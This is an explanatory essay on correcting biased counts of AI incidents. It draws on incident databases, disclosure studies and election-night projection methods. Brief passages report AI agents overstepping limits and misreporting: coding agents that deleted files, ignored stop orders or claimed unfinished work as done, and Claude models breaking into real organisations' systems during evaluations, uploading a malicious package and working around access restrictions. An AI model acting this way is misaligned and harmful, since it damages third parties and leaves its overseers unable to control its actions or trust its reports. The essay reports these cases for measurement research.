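# Correcting for non-random reporting order when estimating AI incident rates

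## What a count of AI incidents measures

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm, whether or not anyone reports it. Examples include a robotaxi injuring a cyclist and a lawyer filing a brief with citations that a chatbot invented. Public databases hold thousands of accounts of incidents. A rising total may reflect AI becoming more dangerous, as people often assume, but the total also rises when more people use AI, when journalists take more interest in it, or when a database's staff work through a backlog. Estimating how often incidents happen requires separating these causes. Most of the methods for doing so come from fields with the same problem: election-night analysis, where some districts report hours before others; disease surveillance, where many patients never see a doctor; and survey research, where some people never answer.

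The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses "near harm" only for cases where something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

A report is a record of an incident that reaches a database, a regulator or a publication. An incident may have dozens of reports or none.

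### Two databases and how they count

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people submitting reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they find in their ordinary reading, though some run keyword alerts. Human editors then ask whether the source describes a specific event, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. In September 2026, the newest incident on the AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. ID numbers are not exact totals, but they suggest about 1,700 incidents, averaging between four and five reports each.

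The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models where AIID uses editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. Language models label each of these as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news, first from a summary and then article by article, and the cluster gets the most common label. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar entries already in AIM to determine whether to merge them.

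This produces a much bigger collection. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 14,652 entries in early May 2026 and about 19,533 in early December, an increase of a third in seven months, or roughly 23 entries a day.

However, much of the total consists of hazards rather than harms. The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and hazards made up 5,312 of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues tallied. AIM's hazards dated 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Anyone who quotes 19,533 as the number of AI harms is counting predictions as harms. An OECD paper of February 2026, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and treats their rises and falls as patterns of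 media coverage, which is a safer interpretation.

Both databases try to give each incident one entry, and both sometimes fail. AIM gathers articles about an event for four days. The OECD says an article that appears later will probably end up as a separate event, and coverage of a death or a wrongful arrest can continue for months, through the lawsuit and the trial. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. These cleaned counts are surely far below the true number of cases.

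Some entries also merge separate events. One AIM entry dated 1 December 2026 combines a breach of Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. A second entry with the same date appears to describe the same Canadian breach on its own. If so, the count includes the breach twice.

AIID's editors file a later lawsuit or recall under the original incident, which avoids most of the splitting, but they still have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for every family, and AIID has a single entry for it. For a propaganda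 campaign, AIID's rules allow one entry for the whole operation and another for a notable episode within it. An entry may therefore stand for one death or for thousands of conversations. For 2025, 12 AIID entries matched Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm question, and those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries.

### Incidents per what?

Even a perfect list of incidents would supply only the numerator of the incident rate, which is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, measured in units such as conversations, patients or miles driven. The unit is fairly obvious for self-driving cars, and regulators can calculate crashes per million miles, but choosing one is harder in medicine. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three candidates for AI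 in hospitals: every output the model produces, whether or not a clinician sees it; every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation; and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active.

A hypothetical hospital group has 40 AI incidents in one year and 60 in the next. Its clinicians see the same number of patients in both years, but in the second year they consult the AI more often and the software produces twice as many background risk scores.

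| Unit of exposure | Year 1 | Rate, 40 incidents | Year 2 | Rate, 60 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 10 million | 4 per million | 20 million | 3 per million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 4 per 10,000 | 150,000 | 4 per 10,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 50,000 | 8 per 10,000 | 50,000 | 12 per 10,000 |

All three calculations are correct, although the rate falls by a quarter in one, stays flat in another and rises by half in the third. A patient deciding whether to worry would want the bottom row, while an engineer comparing two versions of the model might want the top one.

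The choice of unit often depends on what a hospital can count. Santoro points out that most electronic health records do not flag AI-assisted decisions, so hospitals cannot count them directly. Encounters are the easiest to approximate, but an encounter in which the AI did something trivial then counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis. Whichever unit is used, determining whether the AI caused the bad outcomes requires a comparison with patients whose doctors worked without it.

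### The four factors behind a count

A group is a set of incidents that share a trait such as sector, language or type of deployer. (A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the developer that built it.) For group *g*, on average:

reports received by time *t* = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability × share of eventual reports that have arrived by *t*

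or, in symbols,

$$R_g(t) = E_g \times \lambda_g \times p_g \times F_g(t)$$

"Reports" here means first reports, so an incident counts once no matter how many newspapers cover it. Anyone applying the formula has to remove duplicates first.

In the hospital group's first year, exposure *E* is 100,000 AI-assisted decisions and the incident rate *λ* is 4 per 10,000, so there are 40 incidents. The reporting probability *p* is the chance that an incident is ever reported. If *p* is one in four, 10 of the 40 will eventually be reported. The reporting delay is the time between an incident and its first report, and *F* is the share of those eventual reports that have already come in. If *F* is 60% at the end of the year, the file holds six reports. An analyst who divides six by 100,000 gets a rate of 0.6 per 10,000, less than a sixth of the true rate.

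Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that raw counts combine: the propensity to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. The formula splits the propensity to report into *p*, the share of incidents that will ever be reported, and *F*, the share of those reports that have arrived so far, because only *F* increases with time. Suppose two sectors have 1,000 incidents each. In the first, half the incidents will eventually be reported, but only a fifth of those reports have arrived. In the second, only a tenth of the incidents will ever be reported, and all of those reports have arrived. Both sectors show 100 reports today, but the first will eventually reach 500 while the second will stay at 100.

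Today's file contains equal numbers of reports from the two sectors, which gives the false impression that their final totals will also be equal. The final totals will be misleading too, because they will differ by five to one even though the sectors had the same number of incidents. Old records can show how long reports in a sector usually take to arrive, which helps estimate *F*, but they contain no delays for incidents that nobody ever reports.

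Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it to one value. Report counts alone do not identify the incident rate *λ*, because doubling *λ* would change the counts in the same way as doubling the reporting probability *p*.

### From incident to database entry

The reporting probability is the product of an incident's chances of passing each of several stages. Mengesha and colleagues describe six: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope.

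Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) passed every step required for an incident to be counted. An AI scribe, a tool that transcribes medical appointments and writes them up, reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. Somebody had to notice the claim and attribute it to the scribe rather than the doctor, and some trace of the error had to survive. Somebody also had to tell a person who would publish it, in this case at the Australian broadcaster ABC. The story then had to reach AIID, whose editors had to agree that a false drug claim in a medical record is a harm. ABC's story dates from 14 August 2026, and AIID lists the incident under 18 September.

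The chances of passing each stage multiply, so if an incident had an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages, only 26% of incidents would become entries. The delays at each stage add up. Scope differs slightly from the other stages because an event that fails there may not be an incident under that database's definition, and definitions vary between databases.

Different incidents drop out at different stages before they can be counted. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Thousands of people each lose a little, no single claimant can afford to pursue it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. A shocking answer from an American chatbot, by contrast, can go viral and draw a company statement. These are reasoned illustrations, not measurements, but the difference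 in *p* between them must be very large.

Which incidents enter a database depends on what the people who run it choose to look for. Between May and July 2026, AIID added 148 incidents, including a noticeable cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos prompted him to search the local press for earlier cases. That search could have produced the cluster even if harm in Kosovo had not risen. In September, AIID also listed the case of a Kansas police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife, almost four years after a local news story reported it in October 2022. A reporting delay therefore means little unless one specifies which collection it refers to.

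### Two kinds of missing data

Whether anyone can repair a count depends on why the missing incidents are missing.

Data are missing at random when their absence depends only on recorded traits. Despite the name, the gaps can be very uneven. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong drug doses in English and in Swahili. Half of the English incidents reach a database, but only a tenth of the Swahili ones do. Within each language, serious and mild cases are equally likely to be reported. An analyst who knows those two probabilities can correct for the gaps by counting 100 English reports as 200 incidents and 20 Swahili reports as another 200.

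Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the unseen value itself, even after the analyst accounts for the recorded traits. Suppose hospitals openly log minor errors by AI scribes but settle serious ones under confidentiality agreements. Of 90 minor errors and 10 serious ones, 45 minor errors and one serious one are reported. Serious errors then make up one in 46 reports, although they are one in ten of all errors. Grouping the reports by language or hospital size does not remove the bias, because serious errors are still underreported within each group. The bias can also run the other way, if reporters cover deaths and ignore small mistakes. To correct for either bias, the analyst needs to know how severe the unreported incidents were, which the reports do not show.

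Researchers have four main responses to these problems. Some would model the missing reports, using past delays and each group's reporting habits to estimate the total from incomplete data. Statisticians call this nowcasting when the total is for the present. Others would use inverse-probability weighting, which counts each reported case as one divided by its probability of being reported, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. More modestly, some would compare trends instead of estimating levels, assuming that *p* and *F* stay steady enough to cancel when one year's count is divided by another's. Others think calculations can't make up for missing records, and that governments and companies should collect better ones through reporting duties, platform data and audits.

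## Which sectors, languages and companies are reported first, late or never

To use any of these methods, an analyst needs to know how reporting differs between groups. Database entries alone can show that one group has more entries than another. To show that a group's incidents are reported late, the analyst needs two dates for each incident, one for the event and one for its first report. Identifying incidents that were never reported requires a second record of the same events, such as a company's own logs.

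Many incident records lack a starting date for the harm, so nobody can calculate a reporting delay from them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIID and AIM with a third public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The records gave a starting date for the harm in 4,276 cases. For the others, more than half, the only date was the one under which a database listed the incident.

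### Sectors

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, sorted the 905 entries that AIAAIC held on 5 May 2024 by sector. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts came first with 193 entries (21.3%). The car industry had 86 (9.5%), politics 75 (8.3%), technology 60, education 58, and banking and financial services 40 (4.4%). Business and professional services came seventh with 35. No health category made the top seven, so none had more than 35 entries, less than a fifth of the top category's total.

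These counts are reliable, but any explanation of the order is guesswork. Publicity must account for some of the gap between entertainment and medicine, though AI may also do more harm in entertainment, since anyone can make a fake video of a singer. The fake video is public from the moment it does harm, and the singer's fans and lawyers both have reasons to complain. A wrong line in a patient's notes sits in a confidential file, and the patient may never learn that software wrote it. Similarly, in banking, a rejected applicant sees the rejection but usually not the model behind it.

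If that reasoning is right, many medical and financial incidents are never reported, and waiting longer won't help. AIAAIC's totals show a skew but can't confirm the reasoning, because there are no figures for how much each sector used AI and no separate list of medical incidents to check against.

### Countries and languages

In the same snapshot, the United States had 424 of the 905 entries, or 46.9%. The United Kingdom had 59 (6.5%), China 53 (5.9%), India 21 (2.3%) and Canada 18 (2.0%). AIAAIC's country field covers both where an incident originated and where it had its main effects, so an American chatbot that harms someone in Kenya could appear as an American incident.

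A high share of entries can reflect heavy use of AI as easily as heavy reporting. The United States had about 20 times as many entries as India. If Americans used AI 20 times as much, and each use was equally risky, incidents in the two countries could have had the same chance of reaching AIAAIC. If Americans used it only four times as much, at the same risk per use, an American incident must have been five times as likely to be included. The snapshot doesn't show whether either of these scenarios, or something in between, is correct.

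The snapshot is also two and a half years old, so 46.9% is not a reliable figure for today's share. In more recent work, Allmendinger and colleagues repeat the concern, warning that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. They list this as a limitation of their data but did not measure it.

The evidence on language is weaker still, because it concerns the language of the sources rather than of the incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that AIID's most common sources were the Guardian (143 reports), the Verge (95), the New York Times (94) and the Washington Post (71), followed by Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. All eight publish mainly in English. But an English-language newspaper can cover an incident in Jakarta, so we can't tell from this list how many incidents outside the English-speaking world are missing from AIID.

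Four named people had submitted about half of AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that by March 2025, when the database had 962 incidents, a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors. If none of these people reads Indonesian, Indonesian incidents probably have to wait for English-language coverage, which many will never get.

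Atherton's search of the Kosovo press is a small example of how this works. For the incidents he found, the result was a delay. For incidents in countries where no editor has looked, the result so far is silence, and from the outside the two are indistinguishable. (Whether models also fail more often in some languages is a question about the incident rate, which researchers can test directly.)

### Companies

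Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to July 2026 with 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet had 86, Meta 81, Tesla 36 and Microsoft 35, together 78% of the matched incidents. Incidents were similarly concentrated in the larger collection that Allmendinger and colleagues built, where Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft made up 76% of the 1,901 incidents at listed companies. That total leaves out OpenAI because it is private, but OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

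Billions of people use Google's services, so Alphabet could have the most incidents and still have one of the lowest rates per use. Its incident count doesn't show that its products are unusually dangerous. Google's fame probably also raises the count, since journalists report mistakes by Google that they might ignore from a regional insurer's chatbot. Nobody can separate the effects of heavy use and fame without usage figures for both companies.

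Company totals also omit incidents that can't be attributed to a company. Of Chincholikar and Chawla's 1,389 incidents, 398 were attributed only to individuals or generic culprits such as "scammers", and another 400 involved organisations that the researchers could not identify with enough confidence. The problem is worst for deliberate misuse, which made up 3,828 of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents. In 1,706 of those misuse incidents, no company was recorded as having supplied or deployed the AI. Fraudsters who clone a voice, for example, have no reason to reveal which product they used. Ranking companies by incident count therefore favours those whose tools leave no trace of their origin.

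### What companies tell their investors

Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about important risks and events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Researchers can therefore take incidents that are already public and check whether the company mentioned them in its filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla chose their main method in advance, then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after each of the 307 incidents.

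| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The keyword search probably missed little. For 40 incidents with no specific disclosure, the researchers read all the relevant filings in full and found nothing the search had missed.

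The evidence suggests that companies mostly leave these incidents out of their filings rather than disclose them late. Three of the seven disclosures came within six months and all seven within a year, and extending the search to two years found no more. Some recent incidents did not yet have two years of filings to search, but of the 252 with a full year, 97.2% were still left out.

Most of the disclosed incidents had cost the company money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported in its filings that its house-pricing failure cost about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi company, Cruise. Severity may also affect disclosure, but seven cases are too few to tell. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 that did limited harm.

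Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar figure with a larger sample of 1,901 incidents, of which companies had reported 33 (1.7%) themselves. Both studies draw on AIID and on many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples. Neither figure measures how likely companies are to report incidents in general, because every incident in both studies had already become public by another route, and companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. For a company of Alphabet's size, very few incidents meet that standard.

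Their study also used a looser test, which was whether the filings had at least warned about that type of risk. They had for half the incidents. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla had warned about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before 8 of 150. Companies had warned in advance of 58% of incidents when they had supplied the AI system, but only 24% when they had only deployed it, which suggests that filings are a poor source of information about deployers.

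The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies have become more willing to say that AI might go wrong, but most of these warnings mention no actual incident, so the drop doesn't show that companies have become more willing to admit incidents.

Since 2023, AIID's editors have tagged public responses from the organisations responsible for an incident. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

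### Slow, private and diffuse harms

The type of harm may affect reporting more than the sector or the company does. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. A third were cases of sexualisation (316) or sexual exploitation (131). Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. They found no cases of desensitisation, although their classification included it.

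They caution against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most, because dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates and passed them around. The case had victims, culprits, images and a date, and it was reported worldwide. When a child gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, there is no comparable event to report. The parents may notice a change without connecting it to the chatbot, and no single conversation would look alarming if they read it.

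In one of the study's cases, a 14-year-old talked for months with a character on the companion service Character.AI before dying by suicide in 2024. The researchers classified the incident by its outcome, as a loss of life. No one had reported the growing attachment before the death, and an equally strong attachment will usually go unreported if the child survives.

The databases' definition of an incident makes this worse. Like most people who study incidents, Jiao and colleagues counted only distinct events or episodes that had become public through credible reporting. A harm with no clear beginning doesn't qualify, even when somebody notices it. Some slow harms are still recorded, including 79 cases of addiction. Many of these probably come from lawsuits and regulators' investigations, because a court filing turns years of compulsive use into a distinct event with a date and a defendant.

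Diffuse harms rarely get that far because, as in the credit-scoring example, no single person has lost enough to sue. The exceptions tend to involve someone who can measure the loss. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an incident in November 2024 in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The sites could measure this loss from their visitor counts, even though readers who never saw the articles could not know what they had missed.

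The numbers in this area count only reported incidents. It is a convincing inference from how reporting works that slow and diffuse harms go largely unreported, but nobody can estimate the true number of addiction cases from the 79 reported without an independent source, such as a survey of children.

### What users post

Some users post their own evidence instead of going through journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 to find AI systems that had deceived their users or pursued goals the users did not want. Language models filtered and scored the posts. After removing duplicates, the researchers were left with 698 incidents, many involving coding agents that deleted files, ignored orders to stop or claimed to have finished work they had not done.

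Posts like these can appear within minutes, whereas a news report can take days, weeks or months to enter a database. The researchers cite a Replit coding agent whose misbehaviour first came to light on X. They also argue that news coverage favours stories that are novel, emotional or deadly, so newspapers are unlikely to report on a coding agent that quietly breaks a rule.

Social media also has biases. The search only accepted posts that contained an image or a link to a shared chat, along with words suggesting deception or shock. So the user had to notice the problem, find it surprising, save the evidence and choose to publish it. The researchers picked X partly because people who use AI professionally, or worry about its safety, post there. The search is therefore likely to find a programmer whose agent wipes a hard drive, but it may miss a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot about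 an embarrassing illness and is reluctant to post a screenshot.

Successful deception is also missing, because users can only post the lies they catch. The researchers found no clear case in which a model's stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice. The data can also include false reports, because screenshots can be fake and users can mistake an ordinary bug for scheming. The scoring was meant to exclude these, but 516 of the 698 incidents got the lowest qualifying score.

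Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose only by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3, so more discussion on X does not fully explain the increase. The researchers acknowledge that far more people may have been using agents by March, and that users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. It is impossible to tell from the posts how much of the increase came from either change.

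### What developers found in their own logs

The best evidence of silence comes from AI developers, who can search records that nobody else sees. In 2026 several disclosures followed one another.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

**30 July.** The news had prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Claude was supposed to break into fictional companies in a simulation without internet access. The simulation was connected to the internet, however, and in three incidents, the earliest in April, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's staff began the search on 23 July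 and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims they managed to reach had not noticed anything.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that an automated search of recent internal tests had found more badly configured test environments that models had made use of, but no further break-ins.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

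On 27 September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) gave a far larger number of incidents, but these were under investigation and some may turn out to be harmless.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to tell a police department that it might have information about a homicide, leaving the name and contact fields blank.

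The January break-in took about eight months to become public, and the earliest of the other three took more than three months. These delays depended on when somebody decided to look, so an analyst could not have predicted them from the usual lag between an event and its news coverage. Without the searches, the break-ins would probably never have become public. One of them began with a malicious software package that Claude had uploaded to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but presumably no one there knew that an AI had written it.

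The first search also provides a count of exposure, which news databases lack. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about four per 100,000. That rate applies only to these tests, in which Claude had instructions to attack and lacked its usual safeguards. It is also incomplete because the search missed the January incident.

Ranking companies by reported incidents penalises those that search for incidents and disclose them. Anthropic's searches added incidents to its public record, while a developer that never searched would have added none.

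Early reports can also get the cause wrong. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, after experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. A database that classified the incidents in July without updating them later would list the wrong cause.

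## The case for election-night methods: projecting from early reports

Election analysts have spent decades correcting early counts they know are unrepresentative. Some places report hours before others, and the early ones often favour one party, but newspapers and electoral authorities still want an estimate the same night. If the order of reporting depends on traits that analysts have recorded, such as how rural a place is, they can use those traits to estimate what the missing places will add. Statisticians call results like these "missing at random". The best argument for borrowing these methods is that analysts have used them in public, against a deadline, and could then compare their estimates with the final count.

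### Bolivia's early count

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, coined the term "early-count mirage" for the false belief that an early lead will last unless there is fraud. More broadly, the term describes the false impression that the first results resemble the final total. In a 2018 congressional race in California, Young Kim led by three points with 65% of the votes counted but lost by three points.

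The mirage had much more serious consequences in Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019. To avoid a second round, President Evo Morales needed at least 40% of the vote and a ten-point lead over the runner-up, Carlos Mesa. With 83.85% of tally sheets in the preliminary count, he led by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then published no updates for almost 24 hours. When updates resumed, his lead was 10.15 points, and the final official margin was 10.57. The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent observers, called the change in the trend "drastic and hard-to-explain". Protests followed. Three weeks after the vote, an OAS audit having repeated the concern, the heads of the army and police asked Morales to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

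Idrobo and colleagues traced most of the shift to the way Bolivia counts votes. Randomly chosen voters from each polling booth count its ballots by hand and fill in a tally sheet, which an operator photographs and sends in through a phone app. Booths whose voters have more schooling usually have counters with more schooling, who finish slightly sooner. Voters with less schooling were more likely to support Morales. The differences in speed were small, but nearly all of the 34,555 sheets came in between 4:30 and 9 p.m. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order. Morales's average margin in newly arriving sheets rose from near zero to about 40 points over the evening. Most of that rise disappeared after the researchers adjusted for education, rurality, region and the number of registered voters, even though their education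 figures covered whole municipalities rather than single booths.

An overnight pause in checking the sheets then produced a sudden jump. Staff normally checked sheets in roughly the order they arrived, but after the pause they drew them at random from a large pile. Suppose, adapting the researchers' example, that Morales's share rises by half a point with each sheet, from 10% on the first to 59.5% on the hundredth. Staff check 50 sheets in order, ending at 34.5%, and stop for the night. In the morning they pick at random from the other 50, which average about 47%, so his share jumps by almost 13 points even though no votes have changed. Similarly, if the editors of an AI incident database stop for a month and then work through the backlog in no particular order, the mix of new entries can change abruptly even though the incidents themselves have not.

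The data available on election night already indicated a lead of about ten points. CEPR (2019), a Washington think tank that was sharply critical of the OAS, filled in each uncounted sheet with a counted one from the same precinct, scaled to the number of eligible voters. If the precinct had no counted sheets, CEPR used one from another precinct at the same location, then from elsewhere in the municipality, then from progressively wider areas. For example, no ballots from Bolivians in Colombia had been counted yet, so results from a polling place in Brazil might be used instead. Over 500 random repetitions, the projected margin averaged 10.35 points. The margin in the early count was 2.70 points below the final margin, and the projection closed 2.48 points of that gap.

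The range around the projection was much less successful. In 80% of the repetitions the margin fell between 10.30 and 10.40, but the actual margin was 10.57. The range was far too narrow because it reflected only the random choice of which counted sheets the program copied, and not the possibility that uncounted places differed from their counted neighbours.

CEPR later paid two researchers, Jack Williams and John Curiel, to check its work. They projected the rest of each partly counted precinct from the sheets it had already submitted, which raised Morales's lead to 9.46 points with 97.78% of the vote included. For precincts with no early results, they used similar small precincts to estimate a lead of 29.42 points. They concluded that this was enough to bring his overall lead above ten points, but they had calculated the lead required in those precincts using actual late results from the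 partly counted ones, which were a point better for Morales than projected. Using projected figures throughout gives an overall lead of about 9.9 points, although their separate simulations averaged more than 10.3. Projection could show that a lead of 7.87 points would grow to about ten, but not reliably whether it would pass ten.

### Why the dispute continues

Irfan Nooruddin, the political scientist the OAS had hired to analyse the vote, defended his conclusions in Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia’s 2019 election was problematic. Here’s why* (2020). In the last 5% of the count, Morales gained 167,000 votes and Mesa 50,000. In the department of Chuquisaca, Mesa's average lead of 12 points became a 44-point lead for Morales. Nooruddin accepted that booths that reported late might lean towards Morales, but thought the change at the 95% mark was too sharp for that to explain.

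Idrobo and colleagues found that the break was an artifact of a smoothing method that distorts data near a cut-off. It disappeared when they switched to a more suitable method. A second OAS graph showed a late surge because someone had sorted the times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. straight after 7:01 a.m.

Another challenge is more relevant to AI incidents because it concerns whether past patterns reliably predict later ones. Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, compared the 2019 election with a 2016 referendum on letting Morales run again, and reported statistically significant fraud. Late booths favoured him in both votes, but the trend was steeper in 2019. In a later version of their paper, they attributed the difference to fraud worth 2.88 points of his margin, without which there would have been a second round. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez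 (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, replied that the two trends had no reason to match, because anything that widens the political gap between town and country also makes late booths differ more from early ones. They also found that the 2016 votes jumped at the same point in the reporting order where Escobari and Hoover had taken a jump in 2019 as evidence of fraud.

The reply is convincing about the statistics, although Idrobo and colleagues say they have not shown that the election was free of fraud. The argument continues in Bolivian politics. Erbol's *Vocal del TSE emprende gestiones para recuperar daño económico por el “fraude”* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a member of the electoral tribunal began trying to recover more than 233 million bolivianos spent on the annulled election.

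The reply also makes projection harder to defend. If the link between reporting order and votes can change in three years, an analyst who applies the old link to a new election can be wrong too. Methods that update the old pattern with results from the new election as they come in are more likely to be accurate.

### Starting from each place's past

Extending the trend in an early count is a simple way to correct it, but the correction fails if the trend reverses. In Peru's 2021 runoff, the count shifted toward the left-wing candidate as rural votes came in, then toward the right-wing candidate in the last 3%, because votes from abroad arrive late, by diplomatic pouch. An analyst does better to check which places have not yet reported and how they voted last time.

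Pavía-Miralles (2005), in *Forecasts from nonrandom samples*, built a model on the idea that a polling station that leaned left at the last election will probably lean left again. The model combines every station's past results with the new results as they arrive, and continuously updates its forecast. He checked it on the 1995 regional election in Valencia, ran it live on election night in 1999, and tried it on three further elections. Its forecasts came close to the final results within minutes of the start of counting, with only a small percentage of votes in.

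The simplest version of the idea takes three steps. The analyst measures how much each reported station has changed since the last election, averages those changes, and adds the average to the old result of every station still missing:

$$\hat{v}_j = v_j^{\text{old}} + \bar{d}$$

Here $v_j^{\text{old}}$ is a party's previous share at missing station *j*, and $\bar{d}$ is its average change at the stations that have reported. Suppose a region's voters are split equally between villages and cities, and a party won 40% in the villages and 60% in the cities last time. The villages report first, and the party wins 43% there. Adding this three-point gain to the cities' old result gives a projection of 63% there and 53% overall. If the party gains only one point in the cities, its final result is 52%, so the projection was one point too high and the early count was nine points too low.

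This works without a representative sample, as long as the change is similar everywhere or depends on traits the analyst can adjust for. Pavia-Miralles and Larraz-Iribas (2008) extended the approach to whichever polling stations are available, and used simulations to check its accuracy with seven kinds of sample in four elections.

### Filling in Mexico's missing polling stations

Mexico's electoral authority takes a random sample of polling stations on election night so that it can publish an estimate at around 10 p.m., but the sampled stations don't report in random order. *Dealing with missing data under stratified sampling designs* (Rodríguez, Nieto-Barajas and Pérez-Pérez, 2022) lists six of these quick counts, none of which had its full sample in time. The share of the sample received by the time of the final estimate ranged from 67.5% in 2018 to 95.1% in 2006. In 2021, when the aim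 was to forecast the seats in the Chamber of Deputies, 5,040 of 6,345 sampled stations (79.4%) had reported by 10:35 p.m.

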